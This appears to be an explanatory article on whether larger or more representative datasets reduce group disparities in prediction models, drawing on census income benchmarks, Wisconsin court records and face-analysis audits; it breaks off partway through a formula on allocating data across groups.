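# Does More Data Reduce Group Disparities? Dataset Size, Fairness Benchmarks and Persistent Inequality

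## What fairness benchmarks measure and what "more data" can mean

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how prediction models used by lenders, courts, hospitals and employers treat different groups of people, such as races or sexes. Much of this research uses fairness benchmarks, which are public datasets that pair a prediction task with a label for each person's group. Researchers train a model on a benchmark and measure disparities, or gaps, which are any differences in how the model behaves between groups. One common proposal for closing gaps is to collect more data, which is attractive because it need not reduce accuracy. Whether it works depends on what caused the gap and which data researchers add.

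### Predicting an outcome from records

Most fairness benchmarks are tables with one row per person and one column per variable. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) introduced one such table, ACSIncome, built from the American Community Survey, which is compulsory and which the US Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year. The 2018 version has 1,664,500 rows, each for a person over 16 who worked at least an hour a week and had an income of at least $100. Ten variables describe each person, including age, race, sex, schooling, occupation and weekly hours. The task is to predict whether the person's income exceeds $50,000.

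In the usual notation, X stands for the variables, Y for the outcome (1 if the person has it, 0 if not) and Ŷ for the model's prediction of Y. The dataset records group membership in another column. A model can still use group membership indirectly after that column is deleted. Many other variables correlate slightly with race or sex, and enough of them together identify the group with high accuracy, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain in their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2023).

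Researchers split the rows into a training set and a test set. A learning algorithm uses the training set to find a rule that predicts the outcome from the variables. Usually the rule first produces a probability, such as a 75% chance of an income over $50,000, and a threshold then turns it into a yes or a no. Researchers apply the finished model to the test set, which the algorithm did not use, and compare the predictions with the recorded outcomes. Measuring on the training rows would overstate the model's performance, because the model may have fitted quirks of those particular people. A bigger training set can change the model, while a bigger test set only makes the measurement more precise.

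For years, fairness research relied on a few tabular datasets. The best known is UCI Adult, 48,842 rows from a 1994 census survey, which had appeared in more than 300 fairness papers by 2021. Another is COMPAS, which contains records on defendants in Broward County, Florida. According to the survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), it was created for an outside audit of racial bias in a commercial tool that estimates who will reoffend. The groups compared in fairness experiments are usually defined by race or sex. *No computation without representation* (Kuhlman, Jackson and Chunara, 2020) reviewed the papers from two 2019 conferences and found that 44 of 57 experiments concerned race or gender.

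Researchers now have more datasets to choose from. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) collects 44 tabular datasets, ranging from 118 records to more than 3.2 million. Nearly 60% of them come from the United States. Comparing the gaps between groups in small and large datasets would reveal little about the effect of size, because the datasets also differ in task, population and decade.

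### The measures

Suppose a model gives each person in a test set either a 75% or a 25% probability of having the outcome, and predicts the outcome for those given 75%. The counts in this example are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People in the test set | 800 | 400 |
| People at 75% (model predicts the outcome) | 400 | 100 |
| People at 75% who have the outcome | 300 | 75 |
| People at 25% (model predicts no outcome) | 400 | 300 |
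| People at 25% who have the outcome | 100 | 75 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome. It is 50% in group A (400 of 800) and 37.5% in group B (150 of 400). Base rates describe the population or the dataset and don't depend on any model.

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people with the outcome whom the model predicts to have it, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1). It is 300 of 400, or 75%, in group A and 75 of 150, or 50%, in group B, so the TPR disparity is 25 percentage points. The false negative rate is one minus the TPR, so the model misses 25% of the people with the outcome in group A and 50% in group B.

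The false positive rate (FPR), P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0), is the share of people without the outcome whom the model wrongly predicts to have it. Here it is 25% in group A (100 of 400) and 10% in group B (25 of 250). A model satisfies equalized odds when the groups have the same TPR and the same FPR.

The task determines which of these errors causes harm. When a model predicts whether someone will repay a loan, a false negative denies credit to a person who would have repaid. If it predicts reoffending, a false positive may keep someone in jail who would not have reoffended.

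Demographic parity requires a model to give positive predictions to the same share of each group, regardless of the true outcomes. The model in the table gives them to 50% of group A and 25% of group B, so it fails by 25 percentage points. US employment practice uses the ratio of the two rates. Under the four-fifths rule, which *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes, a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact. The ratio in the example is 50%, which is below that threshold.

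A model is calibrated if, among the people it gives a probability p of an outcome, a share p have that outcome. In the table, 300 of the 400 people in group A who were given a probability of 75% have the outcome, as do 75 of the 100 in group B. Among those given 25%, 100 of 400 in group A and 75 of 300 in group B have it. The model is therefore calibrated in both groups. Its predictions are also correct 75% of the time in each group.

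So a model can be calibrated and equally accurate for two groups and still miss people in one group at twice the rate of the other. Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that calibration and equal error rates generally conflict when base rates differ, so this result is not specific to the invented numbers. A statement that a model "has a disparity" is incomplete without the measure used.

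Real base rates can differ widely between groups, and they depend on how the task is defined. The task in the Adult benchmark is also to predict who earns more than $50,000. According to Ding and colleagues, $50,000 was the 76th percentile of US incomes in 1994, but the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. The base rates were therefore roughly 24% overall, 12% for Black people and 11% for women. A different income threshold would have changed all three.

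### What a disparity leaves open

A disparity describes one model on one dataset. Judging whether it reflects injustice also requires knowing how it arose, which the dataset rarely shows. Suppose two firms each accept half of group A and a quarter of group B. In one, a manager turns people away out of spite. In the other, the manager gives everybody the same test, and members of group A have had better preparation for it. Both cases are cause for concern, but they call for different remedies, and the acceptance rates alone cannot distinguish them. The textbook chapter *Classification* calls measures of this kind observational. If group, outcome and prediction are all yes-or-no variables, every such measure can be calculated from the frequencies of their eight possible combinations, which do not identify the cause of a disparity.

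A gap of zero can also hide unequal treatment. A company can hire from two groups at the same rate but choose carefully in one and carelessly in the other. Demographic parity holds, but the carelessly chosen hires perform worse, which gives their group a bad record for the next round of hiring. Kuhlman and colleagues give a medical example in which equal shares of every group receive treatment for a condition, but doctors trust certain patients less with pain medication, a difference in access that the parity measure does not capture.

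A gap between groups is not always unfair. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) use "discrimination" for any difference in error between groups, but they acknowledge that people may not consider such a difference discriminatory in some domains.

People can also read too much into a benchmark's subject matter. According to *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022), Bao and colleagues warned that when researchers use COMPAS records to test methods, readers may mistake the results for findings about criminal justice. Ding and colleagues similarly distinguish their benchmark tables, which are meant for comparing prediction methods, from the census data that social scientists use to study inequality in income or housing.

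### Structural inequality

Structural inequality means lasting differences in people's circumstances and chances that institutions, laws and past decisions produce and reinforce. This reinforcement distinguishes it from a single unfair decision. Unequal housing contributes to unequal schooling, which contributes to unequal work, and the arrangement can outlast the people who set it up and any prejudice they had.

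Housing in the United States helps link race to income across generations. In the 1930s a federal agency, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, drew maps that graded districts for mortgage lending, with boundaries that followed the race of the residents. Redlining, the practice of refusing loans in the worst-graded districts, channelled Black households into particular neighbourhoods. Tang, London and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* that race, postal code and neighbourhood composition remain strongly correlated as a result. American public schools get much of their funding from local property taxes, so schools in richer neighbourhoods tend to have larger budgets and attract more qualified teachers. Their pupils tend to leave with better qualifications and find better-paid jobs. Their incomes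 are later recorded in the census and help determine where the next generation grows up.

A model that learns from such forms will correctly find that schooling and occupation predict income. The textbook chapter *A broader view of discrimination* makes this point about hiring. If richer families can buy better education and education does improve job performance, an accurate model will rank their children higher on average, and there is no measurement error to correct. The earlier links in the chain do not appear in the table. Adult contains no address information, as Tang and colleagues note, and the software that prepares ACSIncome drops it too.

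Such differences can persist for centuries. The same chapter reports that in the part of South America where Jesuits ran missions until 1767, areas near a former mission still have literacy rates 10 to 15% higher, about 250 years later. A new survey may therefore show very little change from one taken twenty years earlier.

Even when the cause of a disparity is known, people can disagree about whether it is discrimination. A study by current and former Uber employees, among others, found that women driving for the company earned 7% less per active hour than men, and that the whole gap came from where they drove, how experienced they were and how fast they went. The study counted none of this as discrimination. The textbook argues that all three factors could plausibly count, and more trip records would not settle that disagreement. Its example is that women tended to drive near home, in safer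 areas that paid less, and that society puts more of the burden of safety on women.

### Five meanings of "more data"

The remedies that people usually propose for unequal error rates are larger datasets and more representative ones. Both phrases are loose. One can add rows to a table or columns, the new rows can come from various places, and they can go into the training set or the test set. Chen and colleagues already separated extra training examples, examples targeted at one group, and extra variables. With new sources and larger test sets, that makes five cases:

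1. More people from the same population. The training set grows and its mix of groups stays the same. For ACSIncome this would mean questioning more households, chosen in the same way as before. The model then depends less on the accident of who happened to be in the sample.
2. More people from one group. The new rows come from a group that the training set covers thinly, or on which the model does badly. This changes the allocation, meaning the share of the training set that comes from each group.
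3. More variables about each person. The people stay the same and the table gains columns, such as the school funding of the area where somebody grew up. Only an addition of this kind lets a model tell apart two people whose rows are now identical.
4. More sources. The new rows come from another state, hospital, survey or year. The people in them may differ from those on whom somebody will use the model, a mismatch that statisticians call distribution shift.
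5. A larger test set. The model does not change at all, and the estimate of the gap becomes more precise. In the invented table the TPR gap of 25 points has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points, largely because group B contains only 150 people with the outcome. With a hundred times as many people the margin would be about 0.9 points. The thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) argues for treating every fairness audit this way, as a statistical estimate with uncertainty around it.

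Several of these often occur together. Someone who replaces a small census table from the 1990s with a large recent one gets more people, a different population and a larger test set at once, and cannot attribute a change in the gap to any one of them without further work.

None of the five additions changes social conditions such as school budgets or where lenders make loans. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) argues that when decision systems generate inequality through the social structures around them, better data collection cannot always resolve the problem. It may still help, because part of a measured gap may come from small samples or missing variables and have little to do with how society is arranged. The question is how far additions like these can narrow a gap, and how much of it will remain as long as society stays unequal.

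## What happened to disparities on larger census and court datasets

Ding and colleagues compared a 1994 census table with one from 2018 that is about 32 times as large, and found a wider gap between Black and white people in the larger table. The tables also differ in ways other than size, so this comparison alone cannot isolate the effect of more data. A later study of Wisconsin court records varied only the size of the training set.

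### Where UCI Adult came from

The 1994 table is a reconstruction of UCI Adult, which in 2021 was the second most popular of more than 500 datasets in its repository. Its documentation gave the source only as the "1994 Census database", which could have meant any of several Census Bureau data products. Ding and colleagues used the documentation of a closely related dataset to trace UCI Adult to the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 households used to produce the official unemployment figures. UCI Adult came from the survey's annual supplement.

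The supplement had more than 400 candidate variables for the 15 columns of UCI Adult. Ding and colleagues matched the columns one at a time. They translated a candidate variable's codes into those of UCI Adult, and kept the candidate only if every row of UCI Adult then had an exact match in the survey on that column and all the columns already matched. Thirteen columns matched exactly. Country of origin matched once they recoded Russia and Guyana as "unknown". A column of statistical weights never matched. UCI Adult's creators had used the weights to exclude some people, so the failed match probably explains why the reconstruction has 49,531 rows and the original has 48,842.

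The reconstruction recovered each person's income in dollars, whereas UCI Adult records only whether it exceeded $50,000. That cut-off was high for 1994, when the median US income was $26,000. In UCI Adult, only about 12% of Black people and 11% of women earned more than $50,000, compared with 25% of white people and 30% of men, according to *FairTest* (2015).

Accuracy is a poor guide to how well a model treats groups with few high earners. Ding and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted variables. It was right for 85% of people overall, 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women. A model that predicted a low income for every Black person would be right about 88% of the time but would miss every Black high earner.

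### The American Community Survey tasks

Ding and colleagues released the software package folktables to replace UCI Adult. It turns American Community Survey records into five prediction tasks, including ACSIncome. The other four are to predict whether a person on a low income has public health insurance, whether a young adult still lives at last year's address, whether somebody has a job, and whether a worker's commute takes more than 20 minutes. The national tables for 2018 range from 620,937 to 3,236,107 rows. Each task also has 255 separate datasets, one for every state and Puerto Rico in each year from 2014 to 2018.

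The recorded variables predict outcomes much better on some tasks than on others. On ACSIncome, predicting a low income for everyone is right 63.1% of the time. Gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones, is right 79.7% of the time. On the address task, the corresponding figures are 73.6% and 75.7%, so the survey's 21 variables hardly help to predict who has moved.

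### The comparison of 1994 with 2018

Ding and colleagues trained a gradient-boosted model on each of the two income tables, without adjusting for fairness, and measured the true positive rate (TPR) for white and Black people. For 2018 they used 1,599,229 records, slightly fewer than the 1,664,500 in the full task.

| | Reconstructed Adult, 1994 | ACSIncome, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 49,531 | 1,599,229 |
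| Accuracy | 86.4% | 80.8% |
| TPR, white people | 58.0% | 66.5% |
| TPR, Black people | 46.5% | 51.7% |
| TPR gap | 11.5 points | 14.8 points |

The true positive rate rose by 8.5 points for white people and 5.2 points for Black people, so the gap widened by 3.3 points.

Ding and colleagues attribute the disparities to persistent social inequality reflected in the data. Because base rates differ between the groups, calibration conflicts with equal error rates for any model that makes errors. Every model makes some errors on census data, because people with identical records can have different incomes. Ding and colleagues contrast this with tasks such as face recognition, where they expect enough data to push errors towards zero for everyone. Their argument is theoretical, and the comparison does not measure how much of the 14.8 points comes from unequal base rates rather than other causes.

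They write that larger datasets from more progressive times "do not automatically mitigate disparities", and that increased size "doesn't necessarily" do so. This is a weaker claim than saying that extra data has no effect on a gap or makes it worse. The comparison could not support either of those stronger claims, for several reasons.

The two tables come from different surveys with different questions. For instance, UCI Adult records capital gains and losses, but ACSIncome does not. The test sets changed along with the training sets, so the scores measure how the models performed on different people in different years.

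Inflation also made an income above $50,000 less unusual. About 24% of people earned more than that in 1994, and about 37% do in ACSIncome. This change helps to explain why accuracy fell, and the fall does not mean that the larger dataset produced a worse model. The 1994 model beat a constant prediction of low income by about 10 percentage points, and the 2018 model beat it by about 18.

The widening of 3.3 points may also be sampling error. Ding and colleagues give no margins of error for this comparison, but a rough estimate is possible. The test set in their other experiments on the 1994 data had 13,755 people. If about a tenth were Black, and 12% of those earned more than $50,000, the Black TPR is based on roughly 165 people and has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points, much larger than the widening. There is therefore much better evidence that a gap persisted than that it grew.

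The model also matters. It had five decision trees with at most five levels each, the settings that gave the best accuracy in a small search on ACSIncome. A tree of that depth can sort people into at most 32 groups. With the 32,094 training rows used in the other 1994 experiments, each group would contain about 1,000 people on average, already enough to estimate its share of high earners fairly well. Multiplying the rows by 32 would therefore change the model very little. A more flexible model might have gained more from the extra data, though Ding and colleagues believe that well-tuned tree models already come close to the best possible accuracy on these tasks.

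### Moving the income threshold

The reconstruction contains incomes in dollars, so Ding and colleagues could test how much the cut-off matters. They moved it in steps from $6,000 to about $70,000, trained a new model at each step, and measured accuracy, the demographic parity gap and the TPR gap. All three varied substantially, even though the people and the survey stayed the same. A change in the cut-off's position could therefore produce a difference of 3.3 points with the same amount of data. A cleaner comparison of 1994 with 2018 would put the cut-off at the same percentile in both years.

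They repeated the exercise with three methods of enforcing demographic parity. One alters the data before training, one constrains the model during training, and one gives each group its own decision threshold afterwards. Achieving parity reduced accuracy much more with a cut-off near $25,000 than near $50,000. For the method that constrains training, the TPR gap grew steadily as the cut-off rose, even though the method enforced demographic parity. At the highest cut-offs, so few people had the outcome that wide error margins made the methods hard to compare. A paper that tested a fairness method only on UCI Adult therefore tested it at a single, rather extreme point in this range.

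### Changes over time and between states

Ding and colleagues also examined time alone by training a model on national data from 2014 and applying it, unchanged, to each year up to 2018. Its accuracy fell slightly, and its demographic parity gap stayed essentially constant.

For a fixed model, the demographic parity gap depends only on the predictions, which depend on the recorded variables and not on actual incomes. The constant gap therefore means that the groups' schooling, occupations, hours and other recorded variables did not shift relative to each other in a way that changed the gap. The TPR gap, which does depend on actual incomes, was also stable. Both results fit the view that the gaps reflect lasting social differences, although four years is a short time for such differences to change.

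In a second experiment that bears more directly on size, Ding and colleagues trained one model on the combined data of all states and a separate model for each state, then compared the results over the whole country. The national model had far more training data than any state model. It was 81.7% accurate and predicted a high income for white people 17.7 percentage points more often than for Black people. The state models together were 82.8% accurate, with a gap of 16.9 points. The margins of error are 0.1 points for accuracy and 0.2 for the gap, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The state models were still about a point more accurate after an adjustment that brought the gap close to zero in both cases.

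The state models had two advantages over the national model, so this result does not mean that fewer rows are better. ACSIncome has no column for the state where a person lives, so the national model could not adjust for local wages, while each state model did so automatically. Fifty-one sets of five trees can also capture many more patterns than one set. Pooling everyone's records did not make up for either advantage.

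The relation between the variables and income varies from state to state. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) used the 2018 survey to compare how much a single variable could improve income predictions for two groups of full-time employees. It did this for four variables in 50 states, dividing people either by sex or by race. The ratio of one group's improvement to the other's ranged from 0.04 to 3.48, with a median of 0.80. In North Dakota, age was about ten times as predictive for non-white workers as for white workers. Some of the extreme ratios may be due to chance in small groups, but a range this wide suggests that a single national rule will fit some groups in some states poorly.

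### A controlled test of size in Wisconsin

Li, Goel and Ash (2022), in *Data-Centric Factors in Algorithmic Fairness*, isolated the effect of dataset size by drawing small and large training sets from the same court records. The records covered 1,476,967 criminal cases in Wisconsin's circuit courts from 2000 to 2018 that ended in conviction. About 65% of the defendants were white and 23% Black, with smaller numbers of Hispanic, Native American and Asian defendants.

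The task was to predict recidivism, defined as a new offence within two years of the judgment. People in prison have little opportunity to reoffend, so Li and colleagues treated the outcome as missing whenever the sentence was longer than 180 days. This removed 8% of all cases and 13% of those with Black defendants. In the remaining cases, the recorded recidivism rate was 46.4% for Black defendants and 40.3% for white defendants.

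They used seven variables: sex, type of offence, age at judgment, age at first offence, and the number of earlier felonies, misdemeanours and traffic crimes. They trained a logistic regression and XGBoost, a widely used form of gradient boosting. Trained on most of the data, XGBoost was right in 65.9% of cases. Its false positive rate (FPR), the share of people who did not reoffend whom it wrongly labelled likely reoffenders, was 24.5% for Black defendants and 21.6% for white ones. Its false negative rate, the share of reoffenders it failed to label that way, was 47.9% for Black defendants and 51.1% for white ones. Both gaps of about 3 points disadvantaged Black defendants. Gaps between other groups were larger. Native American defendants had an FPR almost 13 points above that of Hispanic defendants.

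To measure the effect of dataset size, Li and colleagues set aside 20% of the cases for testing. They drew 300 random training sets from the remaining cases at each of four sizes (1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 500,000 cases) and averaged the results.

Making the training set 500 times as large changed neither the accuracy nor the gaps for logistic regression. XGBoost became slightly more accurate. Of the four training set sizes, 1,000 cases gave XGBoost its largest gap in false positive rate but its smallest gaps in false negative rate and demographic parity. Most differences between sizes were below one percentage point.

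This experiment provides much stronger evidence about the effect of dataset size than the census comparison, because the population, period, variables and outcome all stayed the same. Two features still limit how far the result generalizes. The white-Black gaps were only about 3 points to begin with, so there was little for extra data to reduce. The model also had only seven variables and so needed few examples, while a dataset with hundreds of variables could behave differently.

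The third limit is that averaging over 300 samples hides how much single models vary. Someone who trains one model on 1,000 cases may get a gap well above or below the average. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) points out that more models seem to perform well when the sample is small, and more observations narrow that set. Extra data can therefore make a single model's gap more predictable even where the average gap does not change.

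Comparing the Wisconsin experiment with an earlier one on COMPAS, which has about 7,000 records, points in the opposite direction from the census tables. *WCLD* (Ash, Goel and colleagues, 2023), the paper that publicly released the Wisconsin data, quotes a logistic regression on COMPAS with a false positive rate of 35% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants, a gap of 18 points. Its false negative rates were 31% and 61%, a gap of 30 points. Logistic regression on the Wisconsin data has gaps of about 2 points in the false positive rate and 1 point in the false negative rate.

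The number of training records cannot explain why the disparity appears almost absent in the Wisconsin data but not in COMPAS, even though the Wisconsin dataset is 200 times as large. Li and colleagues found nearly the same gaps when they trained on 1,000 Wisconsin cases, fewer than COMPAS contains. The datasets also differ in other ways. COMPAS covers people awaiting trial in one Florida county over two years, whereas the Wisconsin data covers people already convicted in 72 counties over 19 years. Any of these differences might contribute to the contrast, and so might the choice of variables.

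### Other changes to the Wisconsin data

Li and colleagues then changed the training data's composition, time period and variables. Several of these changes had larger effects than dataset size did.

They first changed the balance between Black and white defendants by deleting cases at random, repeating each version 30 times. In one version, white defendants became the smaller group, with 32 for every 100 Black defendants. Another had equal numbers of Black and white defendants. A third equalized the recidivism rates by removing Black defendants who had reoffended, and a fourth doubled the difference in rates from 6 percentage points to 12. In the last version, the two groups had equal numbers of reoffenders and equal numbers of non-reoffenders, so they matched in both size and recidivism rate.

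This last version produced the largest gaps, although one might expect it to produce the smallest. Li and colleagues call the result surprising and leave the explanation to later theoretical work. The error-rate gaps were similar whether they tested on data with the altered balance or on the untouched 20%, so an artificial test set was not the cause. Both groups started with hundreds of thousands of cases, so the experiment provides little evidence about groups too small for a model to learn their patterns. Li and colleagues also only removed records, so they did not test the effect of collecting new ones.

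Models trained on more recent data had smaller FPR gaps. Li and colleagues trained 14 models, each on two consecutive years, and tested each on a later pair of years. For example, the model trained on data from 2010 and 2011 was tested on data from 2013 and 2014. All the models ranked defendants by risk about equally well, but the FPR gap fell from 8 points for the earliest data to under 2 for the latest. The test years also changed, so the gap might have shrunk only because later defendants were easier to treat alike. To check this, they tested all 14 models on the same reserved cases from every year, and the models trained on older data still had much larger gaps.

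It is hard to tell how much of this reflects a change in society. The difference in recidivism rates between the groups shrank over the period. But the average number of recorded earlier offences was about four times as high in 2018 as in 2000, probably because the court system's older records are incomplete. Either way, enlarging a training set with older cases could widen the gaps.

These results do not contradict the stability that Ding and colleagues found from 2014 to 2018. Ding and colleagues tested one model on data from different years. Li and colleagues changed the training years, over a period more than four times as long and with records that varied in completeness.

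Li and colleagues next compared models with and without the defendant's race, and with and without nine variables from the 2010 census describing the defendant's zip code, such as median income, population density and the share of residents who had attended college. Adding the neighbourhood variables reduced every gap for both types of model, while adding race increased the gaps. Neither addition improved accuracy much, apart from a marginal gain for XGBoost.

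The benefit from neighbourhood data is surprising, given the strong link between neighbourhood and race, and it may not hold elsewhere. Li and colleagues note that an earlier study by Ranae Jabri found that neighbourhood information widened the gaps on COMPAS. They similarly warn that the effect of race depends on how the data came about.

Finally, they trained a separate model for each racial group. With XGBoost, the gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants rose from about 3 points to almost 10, and the gap in false negative rates rose from about 3 to almost 13. Accuracy rose by 0.6 points for Black defendants and hardly at all for white defendants. The likely reason is that a model trained only on Black defendants learns from a group with a higher recorded recidivism rate, and so predicts a risk above the 50% threshold for more of them. Training separate models changed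 the gaps by 7 points or more, while a 500-fold increase in training data had mostly changed them by less than one point.

The joint model's overall gap of about 3 points was an average across offences with quite different disparities. Most of the disparity was in traffic crimes, while for felonies and misdemeanours it was small and often ran against white defendants. A model trained only on traffic crimes had smaller gaps on those cases than the joint model did.

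### Later work on training size

Later studies have examined the question in other ways but have not repeated the Wisconsin test on the census tasks. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) trained models on growing shares of 18 fairness benchmarks and tracked the subgroup on which each model performed worst. Subgroups could combine several attributes, such as race and sex. Accuracy for the worst-performing subgroup tended to rise as the training data grew. Some of the accuracy curves were erratic, in two cases because the subgroup had only one or two members.

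This is good news for the people whom a model serves worst, but the experiment measured minimum accuracy, not the difference between groups. That gap can widen even when results improve, as it did in the census comparison, where the TPR of Black people rose by 5 points.

Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, derived a formula for the best trade-off between prediction error and demographic parity that a model of a given size can reach with a given amount of data. The formula is meant to help people who challenge hiring systems under US employment law. They may have to show that a less discriminatory system would have worked as well, and few can afford to train one. With the formula, they could train as few as seven small models and extrapolate to a large one. Cen and colleagues have so far tested it on synthetic data. If it holds on real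 records, it would also predict how the trade-off changes as a dataset grows.

Recent results on the census tasks show that large gaps remain with current methods. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) used the 195,665 ACSIncome records from California, 117,399 of them for training. Gradient boosting reached 82.2% accuracy, with a demographic parity gap of 35.3 points. This gap is the largest difference between any two of five racial and ethnic groups, so it is not comparable with the national white-Black gap of 17.7 points. A single shallow decision tree was much less accurate, at 74.7%, but had a smaller gap of 31.8 points.

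Tabular foundation models follow the same pattern. These neural networks are trained in advance on a very large number of tables, often artificial ones, and can then make predictions for a new table without being trained from scratch. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found that the standard versions were the most accurate and least fair models, both on 120 tasks from the American Community Survey and on 12 tasks from other sources. On those 12 tasks, a version whose advance training included a fairness goal cut the demographic parity gap by 49% and still predicted as well as XGBoost. A stricter version cut the gap by 89%, to about 1 point, with a moderate loss in predictive performance. Both versions were trained in advance only on artificial tables, so the reduction came from changing the training goal, not from adding records about real people.

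None of these studies separates the gap of a particular fitted model from the gap already present in the population. Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker (2025), in *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness*, provide a way to do so. Let D(x) be the true probability of the outcome among people whose recorded variables are x. Their version of demographic parity compares the average of D(x) in the two groups:

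E[D(X) | group 1] − E[D(X) | group 0]

This expression depends on the population and the chosen variables, not on a fitted model, so a larger sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't change the quantity being estimated. A fitted model's gap can differ from it because the training sample was small or the model too simple. In simulations, Rudoler and colleagues found that the usual method, which treats the fitted model as fixed and ignores chance variation in its training sample, more often reported unfairness in populations that had none.

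## Adding people from under-represented groups

The Wisconsin balancing experiment compared two large groups, but many datasets contain very few people from some groups. Adding more people from those groups has a better record of closing gaps than simply enlarging the dataset, and the best-known successes are in face-analysis software.

### The Gender Shades audits

Commercial face-analysis services take a photograph and return labels such as the person's sex. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested the services of Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ in April and May 2017. Existing test sets were of little use for comparing groups. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark, 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women and 59.4% were lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South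 Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale. Buolamwini and Gebru grouped the three lightest types as lighter and the other three as darker.

The table gives the share of each group whose sex the service got wrong. The last two rows come from a second audit in August 2018.

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women, 2017 | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
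| Darker-skinned men, 2017 | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women, 2017 | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone, 2017 | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women, 2018 | 1.5% | 4.1% | 17.0% |
| Gap between worst and best group, 2018 | 1.5 points | 3.6 points | 16.7 points |

Microsoft's service was 93.7% accurate overall in 2017, but it misclassified a fifth of the darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men. The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison within South Africa, whose parliament published uniform portraits of both lighter- and darker-skinned members. There, Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women and made no errors on men or lighter-skinned women.

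The companies' documentation did not describe their training images, so Buolamwini and Gebru could not test whether a shortage of darker-skinned women had caused the errors. They also doubted that skin colour alone was responsible. Darker skin may correlate with facial shapes or gender presentations that were rare in the training images. If so, adding photographs of dark-skinned people from one country might do little to reduce errors for those from another.

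All three companies released new versions within seven months. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) tested these on the same portraits, which no company had been given. Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Error rates for lighter-skinned men, which were already near zero, fell by at most 0.3 points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. These companies' services misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women, respectively, so the improvement was not simply an industry-wide trend.

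IBM (2018) announced a "nearly ten-fold decrease in error-rate" for its service, but the independent audit found that its overall error on the portraits fell less than threefold, from 12.1% to about 4.4%. Its error for darker-skinned women only halved. IBM did not have the portraits, so it must have measured its progress on other images.

The audits also cannot separate the effect of adding people to the training data from the effect of a better classifier. Microsoft collected more diverse training images, revised its test sets and improved the classifier, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft retrains facial recognition AI to better recognize gender across skin tones*. The audits do show that companies could close most of a large gap quickly once they tried.

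### A controlled test with faces

Hong, Kohno and Morgenstern (2023), in *Evaluation of targeted dataset collection on racial equity in face recognition*, isolated the effect of the added people. They trained models to decide whether two photographs show the same person. Each experiment started with people from a single racial group, then added people from that group or one other. Hong and colleagues used three model designs and three public datasets, with 180 to 5,000 people per group for training. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a pair of photographs of one person gets a higher similarity score than a pair showing two people.

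Adding people from any group raised the AUC of every group, but the effect on the gap depended on who was added. Adding people from the group with the lowest AUC raised that group's AUC the most and narrowed the gap, while adding people from the group with the highest AUC widened it. In BUPT, the largest of the datasets, adding faces labelled African narrowed the gap. Adding faces labelled Caucasian widened it, even when the original training set contained none, because the model already had its highest AUC on that group. A developer who relied only on head counts in such a training set would add Caucasian faces and widen the gap.

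Adding a group's own members improved its results most in VMER, which has fewer people than BUPT but more photographs of each. In BUPT, however, adding African and Caucasian faces improved results for Asian and Indian people more than adding Asian and Indian faces did. One possible reason is that faces filled more of the frame in the Asian and Indian training photographs than in the test photographs, but the pattern persisted after Hong and colleagues adjusted for this.

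In these experiments, the advantage of adding a group's own members also shrank as the number already in the training set grew. Commercial developers train on much larger collections, so they may gain less from each new face than the experiments suggest.

In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported that most of the face recognition algorithms it had tested were more accurate for some demographic groups than for others. *FRTE Demographics*, the results page for NIST's continuing tests, has a table last updated in March 2025 that still shows false match rates that differ by age, sex or race. NIST calculates these rates from high-quality portraits of two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. For the related task of estimating age from a face, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*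 reported in May 2026 that the newest algorithms had both lower average errors and smaller demographic disparities.

False face recognition matches can put people in jail. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026. In one case, police detained Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking. Better training data can make false matches rarer, but in this case the police already had surveillance footage showing that the suspect was not pregnant.

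### How many people to add

A developer with a fixed budget has to decide how many people to collect from each group. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a simple model of how that choice affects errors:

error of a group ≈ σ²/m^p + τ²/n^q + δ

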